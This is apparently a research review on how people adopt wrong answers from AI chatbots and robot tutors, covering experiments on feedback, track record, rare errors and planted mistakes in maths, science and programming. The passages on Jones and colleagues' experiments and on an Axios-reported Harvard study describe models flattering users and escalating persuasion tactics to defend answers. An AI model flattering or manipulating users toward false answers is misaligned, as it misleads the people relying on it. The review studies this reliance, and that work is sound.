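The easiest way to check an answer is to remember something that contradicts it. In *From initial trust to critical reconstruction*, all 21 upper secondary students interviewed said they compared an AI's science answers with what they already knew. One had memorised photosynthesis so thoroughly that a reply with its two stages reversed was obviously wrong to them. The interviews could reveal only the errors that students noticed.

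Experience seems to help in *AI Knows Best?* too. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion about a tutoring decision without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly on the same questions, so the tutors' advantage may come partly from resisting bad advice. But being a tutor is only a rough proxy for knowing the answer.

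In the search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people who rated themselves more familiar with the topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Each standard deviation of familiarity was associated with about 36% lower odds of answering correctly (β = −0.45) and about 52% higher odds of agreeing with the chatbot (β = 0.42). Each standard deviation of confidence, however, was associated with 46% higher odds of a correct answer (β = 0.38).

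One possible reason is that people who have read about a topic have also come across its popular mistakes. The researchers asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but the planted answer was Asian elephants, whose 2006 study became more famous. Someone who remembers reading about the elephants will feel familiar with the topic and find the planted answer convincing. That person would score lower on a test of the specific fact than someone who had read about the dolphins. The experiment had no group working without a chatbot, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen elephants anyway.

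The timing of the ratings also matters, because participants rated familiarity and confidence after reading the chatbot's reply and choosing an answer. A fluent paragraph about elephants can make the topic feel familiar, while someone who has looked elsewhere and found the dolphins has good reason to feel confident. Believing the chatbot may therefore have raised participants' familiarity ratings, and catching its error may have raised their confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

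The same caution applies to the experiment's strongest predictor, how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot. People who rated a question one standard deviation harder had about 85% lower odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but also about 79% lower odds of agreeing with a right one. They may be poor at guessing which questions a chatbot will fail, or they may have decided that a question was hard for the chatbot after rejecting its answer.

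Users can misjudge how hard a question is for an AI if they guess from their own experience. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured difficulty separately for people and AI on a set of quiz questions. The AI's accuracy was more than 20 points higher than people's on 45% of the questions, and 18% were hard for both. A question that feels hard is therefore often a good one to ask an AI, but when the AI gets it wrong, the user may have no way of noticing.

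Feeling knowledgeable could also make people ignore a chatbot. *Knowing About Knowing* started from the hypothesis that people who overestimate their own performance rely on AI less. The same person might show both effects, accepting answers that fit their beliefs and rejecting those that don't. Any effect of self-rated knowledge would then depend on whether the planted error is a mistake many people already believe.

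### Separating difficulty from knowledge

The missing experiment would independently vary what participants know, how easily they can check the reply, and how hard they think the question is. For each question, three separate random splits would decide which half of participants first learns a relevant fact, which half gets a quick way to check the reply, and which half reads that most people find the question hard. The chatbot's answer would be randomly right or wrong, and a comparison group in each condition would have no chatbot. Participants would take a knowledge test and rate their familiarity before seeing any reply.

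If the effort of checking matters most, the quick check should reduce adoption of wrong answers even among people who haven't learned the fact. If people can verify only what they already know, the check should help mainly those who have learned it. If feeling that a task is beyond their ability is enough to make people defer, the remark about difficulty should raise adoption without changing accuracy in the comparison group.

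Random assignment of right and wrong answers is essential. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI then always recommended the other one. This ruled out coincidental agreement between a person's first answer and the advice. But only people who had first chosen the right answer received wrong advice, so the design can't separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of already knowing the right one.

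## Feedback and the chatbot's track record

A user who can't check a particular answer can still judge the chatbot by its earlier answers, if they find out whether those were right. Jones and colleagues based four preregistered experiments on this idea. Each participant had five conversations in a row with the same adviser. The researchers varied how often the adviser was right and whether participants learned the correct answers.

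### Five conversations with one adviser

Everyone first answered 30 two-option questions alone. In Experiment 1, 123 students then discussed four of these questions with GPT-4.5. They had felt sure of all four answers, but two were wrong. Depending on the group, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer in all four conversations, in two or in none. In every group, it agreed with the student's answer twice and disagreed twice. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then saw the correct answer.

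In the fifth conversation, which was the test, GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's first answer. That answer was right for about half the students. The share of students who gave up their first answer is a switching rate. Among students whose first answer was right, it is also an adoption rate, because GPT-4.5 was wrong in those conversations.

The table gives the switching rates from the fifth conversation in all four experiments. The last three columns separate participants by what the adviser had done in the first four conversations.

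| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence in first answer | How often the fifth argument was wrong | After four right | After two right, two wrong | After four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5, feedback | 21% | About half | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5, no feedback | 23% | About half | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | 95% | Always | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | 95% | Always | 38% | – | 48% |
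| 3: one-line hint, feedback | 95% | Always | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint, no feedback | 95% | Always | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5, feedback | 90% | About half | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human, feedback | 90% | About half | 51% | 45% | – |

The 67% and 21% in the paper's abstract come from Experiment 3, where students had to abandon an answer they were sure of. The Experiment 1 figures, 95% and 61%, are much higher because students had been close to guessing on the fifth question.

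### Seeing the correct answers

The students in Experiment 1 learned from the feedback. When the always-right adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong adviser, that rate fell from 56% to 35%.

Students adopted a wrong answer more often when their adviser had a better record. Among the 24 students whose adviser had been right four times before arguing for a wrong answer, 96% adopted it. Among the 21 whose adviser had been right twice and wrong twice, 71% did. All of these students had started with the right answer but were not very confident in it.

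More surprisingly, the always-wrong adviser still changed 61% of answers in the fifth conversation, when about 40% of students would have switched by chance. The same students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. On a two-option question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other option. After four misses in a row, the students had good reason to try this, but most took the advice anyway, perhaps because someone who is nearly guessing feels that any argument is better than none.

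### Without the correct answers

Experiment 2 repeated the first with 128 new students, who never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record made no difference. In the fifth conversation, the adviser changed 90% of answers if it had been right every time and 89% if it had been wrong every time.

Those rates are so close to 100% that a good record could hardly have raised them, and the two experiments took place at different times. To address both problems in Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and for the fifth conversation chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Only about 3% would have switched answers by chance. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of students and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the always-wrong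 adviser persuaded 21% and the always-right one 67%.

Half the students in Experiment 3 got one-line hints that named an answer without arguing for it. Hints changed fewer answers than conversations did (17% compared with 42% overall), but students who got feedback were also more likely to follow hints when the chatbot had a good record. People may therefore use an adviser's record to decide whether to follow its advice, as they would with a weather forecast, without building rapport through conversation.

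Shaw and Nave gave the same participants both feedback and a bonus, so they couldn't tell which had reduced adoption. Jones and colleagues paid no bonus for right answers, so feedback can evidently change people's reliance without one. It can increase or decrease reliance, depending on the adviser's record.

### Does reliance only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in a language model and lose it when they see mistakes, rather than building it up through good experience. The clearest support comes from Experiment 4, which had 263 decision-makers, recruited mostly from outside universities through Prolific. In the first conversation, before GPT-5 had any record, it changed 83% of opposing answers. The rate was 90% after four confirmed right answers, which wasn't a significant rise, and 55% after two right and two wrong.

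The results of Experiment 3 fit this account less well. After the adviser had given four right answers, 67% of students who had received feedback let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. The researchers didn't test this difference separately, but with roughly 50 students in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the adviser's right answers confirmed seems to have made these students considerably more willing to follow a wrong one.

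Both results make sense if reliance can rise only where there is room for it. People who are unsure follow the chatbot from the start, so a good record adds little, while people who are sure resist at first and become less resistant as they see a good record. There is also a hint of this in Experiment 4. The adviser happened to be right in most of the first conversations used as a baseline, which made the baseline high. When the researchers instead compared the fifth conversations with first ones in which the adviser was right about half the time, GPT-5's success rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). They hadn't planned this comparison, though, and a different version of it fell short of significance.

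Feedback also tells people how accurate their own answers are. Everyone in the feedback groups learned that two of the four answers they had felt surest about were wrong. That would lower their confidence in a fifth answer, especially if the adviser had been right both times. The researchers chose the questions to produce this pattern, and people whose confident answers are usually right may be less willing to change them.

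### GPT-5 against human advisers

Some participants in Experiment 4 had another participant as their adviser instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended on GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and on the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant or was right, so they aren't adoption rates for errors. In the fifth conversation, when participants had been right and the adviser was wrong, they adopted GPT-5's answer 63% of the time and the human adviser's 33% of the time.

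This doesn't show that people prefer a machine's advice to a person's. Jones and colleagues called both "an advisor", and although 94% of the participants who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, they also got better arguments. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% of theirs. The human advisers had to defend whichever side they were given, and even when that side was true, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, such as one adviser's claim that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity".

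Poor arguments may also explain why a good record didn't significantly help human advisers, since someone who has been right four times but can't explain why may seem lucky.

### Do true answers persuade better?

People need feedback because they can't reliably tell a good argument from a bad one. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations from the first and last rounds, in which a language model disagreed with the participant and its track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

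The gap depended on how confident people were in their first answer. At 50% confidence, the estimated advantage of the truth was about 1 percentage point. At 90% confidence it was about 17 points, almost entirely because people who were confident and right were harder to persuade. The model's estimated success rate with them was 60%, compared with 82% for people who were right but only 50% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who were wrong.

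However, users can't simply trust their own confident answers. Students and other participants were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers had picked questions that mislead people, so the share would be lower for most everyday questions. But people tend to ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of, and on such questions true answers had almost no advantage over false ones.

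Conversation helped people distinguish true answers from false ones, but it also made them adopt more false ones. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, students who talked with the adviser and got no feedback switched to 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones when they disagreed with it. Students given one-line hints switched to 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones, so they kept far more of their own false answers. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9 for conversations and −0.2 for hints.

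Some of the truth's advantage came from the model conceding. One question asked on which day a sourdough starter that doubles in size daily was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of the conversations in which it had to argue for day 5. Without the few conversations in the pooled data that ended in a concession, the truth's overall advantage was slightly smaller and no longer quite significant (p = 0.053), while the effect of confidence was stronger. Dropping them may understate the truth's advantage, though, because the model may have conceded to the people who argued best.

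Rejecting a false answer did not make students distrust the adviser. In the first four rounds of Experiment 2, students sided with the always-wrong adviser in 53% of their disagreements with it and with the always-right one in 83%, so they evidently saw through some of the false arguments. Afterwards they also estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes. Yet they followed both advisers equally in the fifth round. The researchers suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

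Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to successful persuasion. When the model flattered the participant in its opening message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, but was still very persuasive.

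### Feedback in ordinary use

Ordinary users rarely see the correct answer seconds after they choose. As Jones and colleagues point out, the results of financial or dietary advice arrive late and have many possible causes, and some historical questions never get a definite answer. Users also mistake errors they don't notice for right answers, so better-disguised errors do less damage to a chatbot's reputation. A chatbot that is wrong four times in 100 may seem to be wrong only once or twice.

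Challenging the chatbot is a poor substitute for feedback. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more persuasion techniques the model used, including flattery. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models that had to defend a false answer conceded to only 11% of participants who started out disagreeing. But the researchers had instructed these models to persuade, and an ordinary chatbot may give in more easily.

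Even good feedback on individual answers can mislead people. In a prediction experiment in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people relied on an AI more as they saw it perform well. When following it had made one estimate worse, they relied on it less for the next, and that estimate tended to be worse too. The AI was better than they were on average, so a single bad result was a weak reason to ignore it.

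### How often the chatbot is wrong

The chatbots in these experiments were usually wrong on at least half the trials. Current models are wrong far less often on questions of this kind. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models answered most of their film questions correctly. *New sources of inaccuracy* describes evidence that even the best tools still produce some false information, at a rate that varies greatly by topic.

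An everyday user therefore usually meets the first error later than a participant does. If half of a chatbot's answers are wrong at random, a participant is almost certain to get at least one wrong answer in the first ten. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 18%. Most users of the more accurate chatbot would see a run of correct answers before the first wrong one, much like the students who had seen four correct answers confirmed.

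Experiments suggest that when a system makes its errors affects trust, at least among people who can recognise a mistake. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants used a system that made its mistakes either early or late. Those who knew the subject started with low trust if the errors came early, and their trust rose only slightly afterwards. The order had no clear effect on trust among participants without that knowledge. But trust can recover after early errors. *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Based AI Automation Agents* (2023) cites work by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which it did so once the system began to give correct answers. Neither experiment used a modern chatbot, and trust isn't the same as adopting a particular error, as the students who rated their adviser 2.5 out of 7 show.

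Few researchers have varied how often a generative AI tool fails, but Anthis and colleagues did in their experiment on bidding for a diagram tool. Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure in ten attempts, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. With a 50-cent reward for success, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents on average, and one that works half the time is worth 25. Participants lowered their bids by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20, even though they had just read a summary of its failures. The comparison is rough, because they had to write their own instructions for new diagrams and may have expected a different success rate.

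If people respond so weakly to frequent errors, laboratory experiments with a chatbot that is wrong half the time may reflect everyday behaviour better than they seem to. However, bids are evidence of people's willingness to consult a chatbot, not of whether they check its answers.

Lower error rates also make checking less rewarding. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was wrong on a quarter of trials, people overrode about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice, so more than two-thirds of their overrides were mistakes. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, they would reject about 35 right answers for every wrong one. Anyone who got feedback would soon learn to stop rejecting answers. That would usually be sensible, but they would then accept nearly every error.

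### Rare errors and rare targets

Research on visual search gives reason to expect that people will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a letter T among many Ls, and report whether it is there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets when at most one display in ten contained one. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, whose targets are rarer still.

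One explanation is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T that appeared in 10% of displays. The researchers then added 50 extra trials with feedback. For about half the students, every extra trial contained a target, and for the rest, half of the extra trials did. With these, both groups found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials and took longer before reporting that there was no target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. But a later experiment with eye tracking found no change in how many items people inspected. The extra trials seemed instead to draw their eyes towards shapes that resembled the target.

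The effect also appears in tasks other than searching a crowded display. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a similar problem among people who label images to train AI. When abnormal blood cells are rare, labellers answer "negative" more often and miss more of them.

Older research on automation had similar results. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, but they still caught fewer than people who did the task without automation.

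If these findings hold for chatbots, people will adopt a larger share of errors from a chatbot that is nearly always right than from one that is wrong half the time. This doesn't mean people will give more wrong answers overall, because a chatbot that is rarely wrong gives them few errors to adopt. Rare errors are a bigger problem if they have serious consequences, or if the chatbot's good record leads people to use it for more important questions.

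The comparison with visual search has limits. A baggage screener's job is to find weapons, whereas a chatbot user mainly wants an answer. A screener who looks in the right place can see a knife, but a false date may look just like a true one. If people can't recognise an error when they read it, looking for longer won't help, and how rarely errors occur may make little difference to whether people catch them.

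No published experiment seems to have tested the prediction directly, by changing only how often a chatbot is wrong and measuring how often people adopt the same planted errors. In Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues, which comes closest, students who received feedback adopted the final error far more often after four right answers than after four wrong ones. But four conversations are a short history, and no real chatbot is always wrong.

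The main obstacle to studying rare errors is the number of trials needed. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, researchers need 15,000 trials to collect 300 wrong answers, compared with 600 trials if it is wrong 50% of the time. A researcher could give 300 people 50 questions each, put the same planted error last for everyone, and randomly vary whether the chatbot had made zero, one, five or 25 errors before it. Giving feedback to a random half of the participants would show whether the earlier errors matter only when people find out about them.

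### Planting errors on purpose

If rarity does make people careless, a possible remedy is to make errors more common. Airport security already does this with software, required in many countries, that inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags and then notifies the screener that it was a test. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes similar tests for AI, in which an organisation deliberately alters the quality of the AI's advice to see whether its staff notice.

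Becker and colleagues' results suggest that such drills could also make people more watchful, but perhaps only for errors like the ones in the drill. When students searched for two different letters, practice at finding one helped them much less in finding the other. Similarly, an accountant who catches planted arithmetic mistakes every week may still accept a made-up tax rule.

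## Students in mathematics, science and programming

A student who believes a chatbot's mistake may repeat it long after the chat ends. Someone who accepts that a 20% rise and a 20% cut cancel out will probably get later questions about percentages wrong too. Researchers who study learners need to measure both which answers people adopt while using the chatbot and what they can do later without it, because a student can copy a right answer and learn nothing, or adopt a wrong one, find out why it was wrong and remember the reason.

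Students also have trouble catching errors, because they usually ask about things they haven't learned yet. In *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025), a student warned that people who ask a chatbot before thinking "might absorb wrong information without noticing".

### Physics problems and an early ChatGPT

In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 39 students, most of them studying physics or engineering, four problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. 27 students could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 12 could use Google. The researchers didn't plant any errors, but they chose problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve directly, so its answers were almost certain to contain errors.

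Both groups did badly, with students using ChatGPT averaging 1.04 out of 12 points and students using Google averaging 1.83. Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero, compared with one of the 12 Google users. ChatGPT users took 62% of their final answers from its replies. They pasted in the question unchanged in 42% of cases, while Google users did so in 4% of their searches.

Students could also rate each reply as good, neutral or bad. They rated 47% as good, but two physicists judged only about 22% to be correct. Per 100 rated replies, students gave good ratings to about 20 of the 22 correct replies (91%) and 27 of the 78 wrong ones. They therefore believed roughly a third of the wrong replies, and more than half of their good ratings went to wrong replies. Krupp and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 57%, which is too high to be the share of wrong replies that students believed.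 It fits better as the share of good ratings that went to wrong replies (27 of 47), or as a rate that leaves out the neutral ratings.

The design can't show how much harm the errors did. No group worked without a tool, so ChatGPT may have lowered scores or Google may have raised them. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning students at random. The groups had similar scores on an earlier physics test, but nine of the 12 Google users took part online, where nobody recorded their screens.

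The scores also don't show whether a student trusted a bad answer or lacked a good one. A student who recognized every wrong reply still had to solve an Olympiad problem, with 30 minutes to finish four problems. The experiment measured performance rather than learning, because nobody took a test afterwards without the tools.

### A statistics course with planted errors

The experiment in an online statistics course comes closer to measuring learning. According to Stevens News, its 177 learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, even though they had the textbook, search engines and the offer of a bonus. Learners who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

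This gap of about 35 points is measured against learners whose chatbot gave correct help, so part of it may be the benefit of good explanations rather than harm from the errors. If learners with no chatbot would have scored 45%, for example, the errors would account for only about half of the gap.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low practice scores suggest that this was rare, or at least seldom led to the right answer.

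Learners did the practice problems with the chatbot available. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at something. Learners may have felt less capable because they followed the chatbot, got the problems wrong and blamed themselves.

The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of the errors from differences between learners. Such differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they make its exact size less certain.

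People who had used chatbots less and people who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell more among women and among people who knew less statistics beforehand. Prior knowledge could have helped learners even if it didn't make them notice more errors, because they could still solve problems the way they already knew. The difference between women and men is harder to explain, and other researchers should replicate it before anyone designs a course around it.

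Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That is reasonable for a statistician, but a beginner may not know enough to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li suggests keeping the chatbot away from students until they have learned the basics. These results fit that suggestion, but the study didn't compare learners who got the chatbot early with those who got it late.

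### Feedback that is always wrong

The mathematics experiment in *When LLMs Hallucinate* seems to contradict the statistics study. The researchers measured improvement by asking learners the same questions before and after each lesson. Learners whose feedback was always wrong and learners whose feedback was always right both improved significantly more than those who got no feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant improvement.

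The researchers think that learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners who got only wrong feedback spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than those who got no feedback. Learners also rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Someone who has worked out an answer and then reads an explanation that makes no sense may well go back and solve the problem properly.

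Another possibility is that the extra time helped whether or not people noticed the errors. The researchers could test this by making a group without feedback spend just as long on the problems. Wrong feedback may also contain something useful, such as the right formula with the wrong numbers.

Each group had only about 63 people, and a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in another don't establish a difference between them. The results therefore don't show that feedback that is wrong half the time is the worst kind, though it could be if learners can't tell which half to ignore.

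Learners who knew more mathematics were better at recognising when feedback was wrong, but prior knowledge had no detectable effect on how much people learned. The experiment also differs from the statistics course because feedback normally comes after an attempt, so these learners had their own answer to compare it with. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a new topic does not yet have an answer to compare.

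### Classmates with different weaknesses

In a classroom, students also hear wrong answers from each other. Kumar, Vincentius and Mu (2026) imitated this in *Beyond the AI Tutor* with three characters played by GPT-5.2. "Alice" understood concepts but made arithmetic mistakes, while "Charlie" calculated accurately but misunderstood concepts. "Bob" was a tutor who gave hints and corrections and had no assigned weakness. For example, if a £200 coat went up to £240 and was then reduced by 20%, Alice might correctly try to take 20% of £240 but work it out as £38 instead of £48. Charlie might take off £40 because he thinks the cut applies to the original price.

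In the experiment, 315 participants first tried two problems at the level of the SAT, an American university admission test. Most then discussed each problem for five minutes with the two peers, the tutor or all three, while a control group skipped the discussion. After playing Tetris for a minute, everyone worked alone on new versions of the two problems.

| Support during the lesson | Correct on the unaided test |
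|---|---|
| None | About 42% |
| Alice and Charlie | About 48% |
| Bob | About 59% |
| All three | About 65% |

The tutor clearly helped. Accuracy was about 6 points higher with the peers, with or without Bob, but both differences could easily be chance (p = 0.35 and p = 0.31). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the peers contributed meaningfully even without a tutor, but these figures are too weak to support that. They had planned for about 600 participants, but only 315 of their 614 recruits passed the checks for attention and authenticity. The tests also appear to treat each person's two answers as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are.

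The experiment gives some reassurance that errors needn't harm learners, because people who spent the lesson with two mistaken classmates did no worse than people who had no lesson. But the conditions were favourable, since participants knew each classmate's weakness in advance, and when one classmate presented a solution, the other pointed out what was wrong with it. No group had classmates who were always right, so the design can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of extra discussion.

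Participants rated Alice more harshly than Charlie on nearly every quality, including competence and trustworthiness. The researchers suspect this is because arithmetic mistakes like Alice's are easier to see. If so, the errors that most damage a chatbot's reputation may not be the most harmful to learning. A student who adopts Charlie's mistaken idea about percentages can repeat the error in every problem of the same type, whereas a wrong sum affects only one answer.

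### Robots in primary schools

In *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026) tested how readily children believe a machine, with 54 pupils aged about 12 or 13 at two schools in Tanzania. Each pupil talked in Swahili with a small humanoid robot, which introduced itself as either a teacher or a fellow learner. The robot used GPT-4 and helped with five hard problems from past national exams. It also disputed every answer the pupil gave to four easy sums. For example, it argued that 10 × 3 = 13, because with 10 on one hand and 3 on the other, the total is 13.

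On a written test beforehand, 51 of the 54 pupils got all four similar sums right, and the group's overall accuracy was 98%. Yet 13 of the 54 gave up at least one correct answer for the robot's wrong one. Pupils made this switch in about 26 of 216 trials, or 12%. The 216 trials include a few in which the pupil was wrong and the robot gave the right answer, so the adoption rate for the robot's errors is slightly higher.

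The paper concludes that the robot was more persuasive as a fellow learner than as a teacher, because 93% of the answers pupils changed with the fellow learner went from right to wrong, compared with 57% with the teacher. But pupils changed more answers with the teacher, so they gave up a similar number of correct answers with each, about 14 out of 108 with the fellow learner and about 12 out of 108 with the teacher. Most pupils who met the fellow learner thought of it as a teacher anyway.

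Some pupils followed the robot even though they knew it was wrong. They said they suppressed their doubts because it had been right about the hard problems. One had noticed that the robot usually congratulated pupils on right answers and corrected only wrong ones, so the pupil took its correction as proof of having made a mistake. Much like the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, these children relied on the robot's record, even on sums they could do themselves.

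Rutatola and colleagues point out that pupils in Tanzanian primary schools often learn not to contradict a teacher, so a pupil's final answer may show obedience rather than belief. The pupils' average score on hard problems rose from 1.13 to 2.86 out of 5 after the session. The final test left out the easy sums, so it can't show whether anyone still believed that 10 × 3 = 13. The researchers told the pupils about the deception straight away, and teachers went over the correct answers.

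In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong* (2024), Helal, Holthaus and colleagues found more scepticism among 77 pupils in an English primary school. The researchers chose 20 questions so that half of GPT-3.5's responses contained natural errors in the answer or the explanation, and a robot read the responses out. Pupils first wrote down their own answer, then marked one of five faces to show whether they thought the robot was right. They recognised 72% of the wrong answers as wrong and accepted 15%, and they accepted 77% of the right ones. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8, far higher than in the experiments where adults judged hard factual questions.

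Much of this may have come from pupils comparing the robot's answer with their own. A child who has written 12 can mark the robot's 15 as wrong without checking it. Pupils who had solved the question correctly rejected 81% of the robot's wrong answers. Pupils who had got it wrong rejected 64% of its wrong answers, but also 44% of its right ones. The gap between 64% and 44% suggests that even these pupils had some ability to recognise errors, but much less than the headline figure implies.

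The English pupils also had an easier task. They only had to mark a face, whereas the Tanzanian pupils had to disagree with a robot that argued with them. In England, the robot apologised after each wrong answer and a researcher explained the correct one, so the pupils soon learned that the robot made mistakes. The English pupils worked in groups of up to 20 and may have taken cues from each other.

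### When faulty examples teach something

Teachers sometimes give students wrong solutions on purpose. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that students often learn more from working out why an answer is wrong than from studying only correct solutions. They also cite work on "productive failure", in which learners who struggle with a problem before getting instruction do better than those who get instruction first.

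This seems to conflict with the statistics course, but the learners are doing different things with the error. Suppose a teacher shows a class the line "The cut is also 20%, so it is £40 again" and asks what is wrong with it. To answer, students have to notice that the cut applies to £240, which is what the question is meant to teach. If a student reads the same line in a chatbot's reply and believes it, they practise the mistake.

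Perhaps learners only need to know that errors exist. The studies can be compared on this point:

| Study | What learners knew beforehand | What could expose an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics course | They should report any problems | Textbook and web search, if they checked | About 15% chance of reporting an error; practice scores much lower |
| *When LLMs Hallucinate* | Not stated in the summary | Learners' own attempts | More learning from always-wrong feedback than from none |
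| Kumar and colleagues | Each peer's weakness | The other peer, and sometimes a tutor | No sign of harm |
| Rutatola and colleagues | No warning | Pupils' own arithmetic | 13 of 54 pupils gave up a correct answer |
| Helal and colleagues | Learned during the session that the robot made mistakes | Pupils' own answers, then a correction | 72% of wrong answers recognised |

Knowing that errors exist can't be enough, because learners in the statistics course were told to report problems and still missed most errors. A general disclaimer gives learners even less information. They seem to benefit when they know which answer is wrong, or can find out, and then see the correct one. That would explain why the class benefits from the faulty line about the coat while the chatbot user doesn't.

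However, these studies differ in age group, subject and outcome, so the table can't settle the question. A direct test would give learners the same worked solutions, some with a conceptual error, and randomly tell them nothing, that some solutions are wrong, or which ones are wrong. Half of each group would later see corrections, and everyone would take a test alone the following week. If a general warning is enough, learners who get it should do as well as those who know which solutions are wrong. If the correction matters most, it should help even people who had believed the error.

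Some teachers already ask students to criticise ChatGPT's answers. Krupp and colleagues cite a physics lesson of this kind, after which students considered ChatGPT more useful. Their opinion isn't evidence that they learned more physics or got better at catching errors.

### Planting bugs in students' code

*It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) describes beginning programming students using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. They rejected some suggestions but seemed to believe that Copilot would always produce useful, correct code. Other studies cited in the paper found that the model behind Copilot got 20% to 30% of similar tasks wrong. The model made these errors on its own, and few researchers have since planted errors in code for students.

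The largest such experiment, reported in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), involved 917 students in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. For each of five tasks, students described in plain English what a program should do, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the code. Before showing students the code, the system ran it against hidden tests, which are sample inputs with known correct outputs.

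If the code failed the tests, the student saw it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system asked the same model for five versions with a small, realistic mistake, and showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. If none of the five did, the student saw the correct code. In a task to count the negative numbers in a list, for example, one planted bug added 2 for each negative number instead of 1.

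Students could run the code, see which test it failed, and then either edit the code or write a new request. The table shows what they did the first time they encountered a bug in a task.

| First response to a bug | Planted bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Wrote a new request | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Success among those who edited | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Typical (median) size of the edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

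Students repaired 62% of these planted bugs by hand, without asking the model again (the first row multiplied by the third). The paper also gives an overall success rate of 89.9%. That rate counts a new request as a success if the model's next program would have passed before the system planted another bug in it, even though the student hadn't yet repaired anything.

Planted bugs weren't necessarily easier in themselves. The system could plant one only after the model had written a correct program, so every program with a planted bug was one small change away from working. A natural bug often meant that the student had described the task badly or the model had misunderstood it.

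These figures are not adoption rates, because the researchers had warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, and the students then learned from a failed test that this program was wrong. The experiment shows that most beginners can fix a small error once they know it is there, but not how many would have noticed it without the tests.

### What running a program can reveal

When a chatbot wrongly gives the price of the coat as £200, nothing on the screen shows the error, but a faulty program may crash, print something absurd or fail a test. The student gets this feedback within seconds, and it doesn't depend on how convincing the chatbot sounds.

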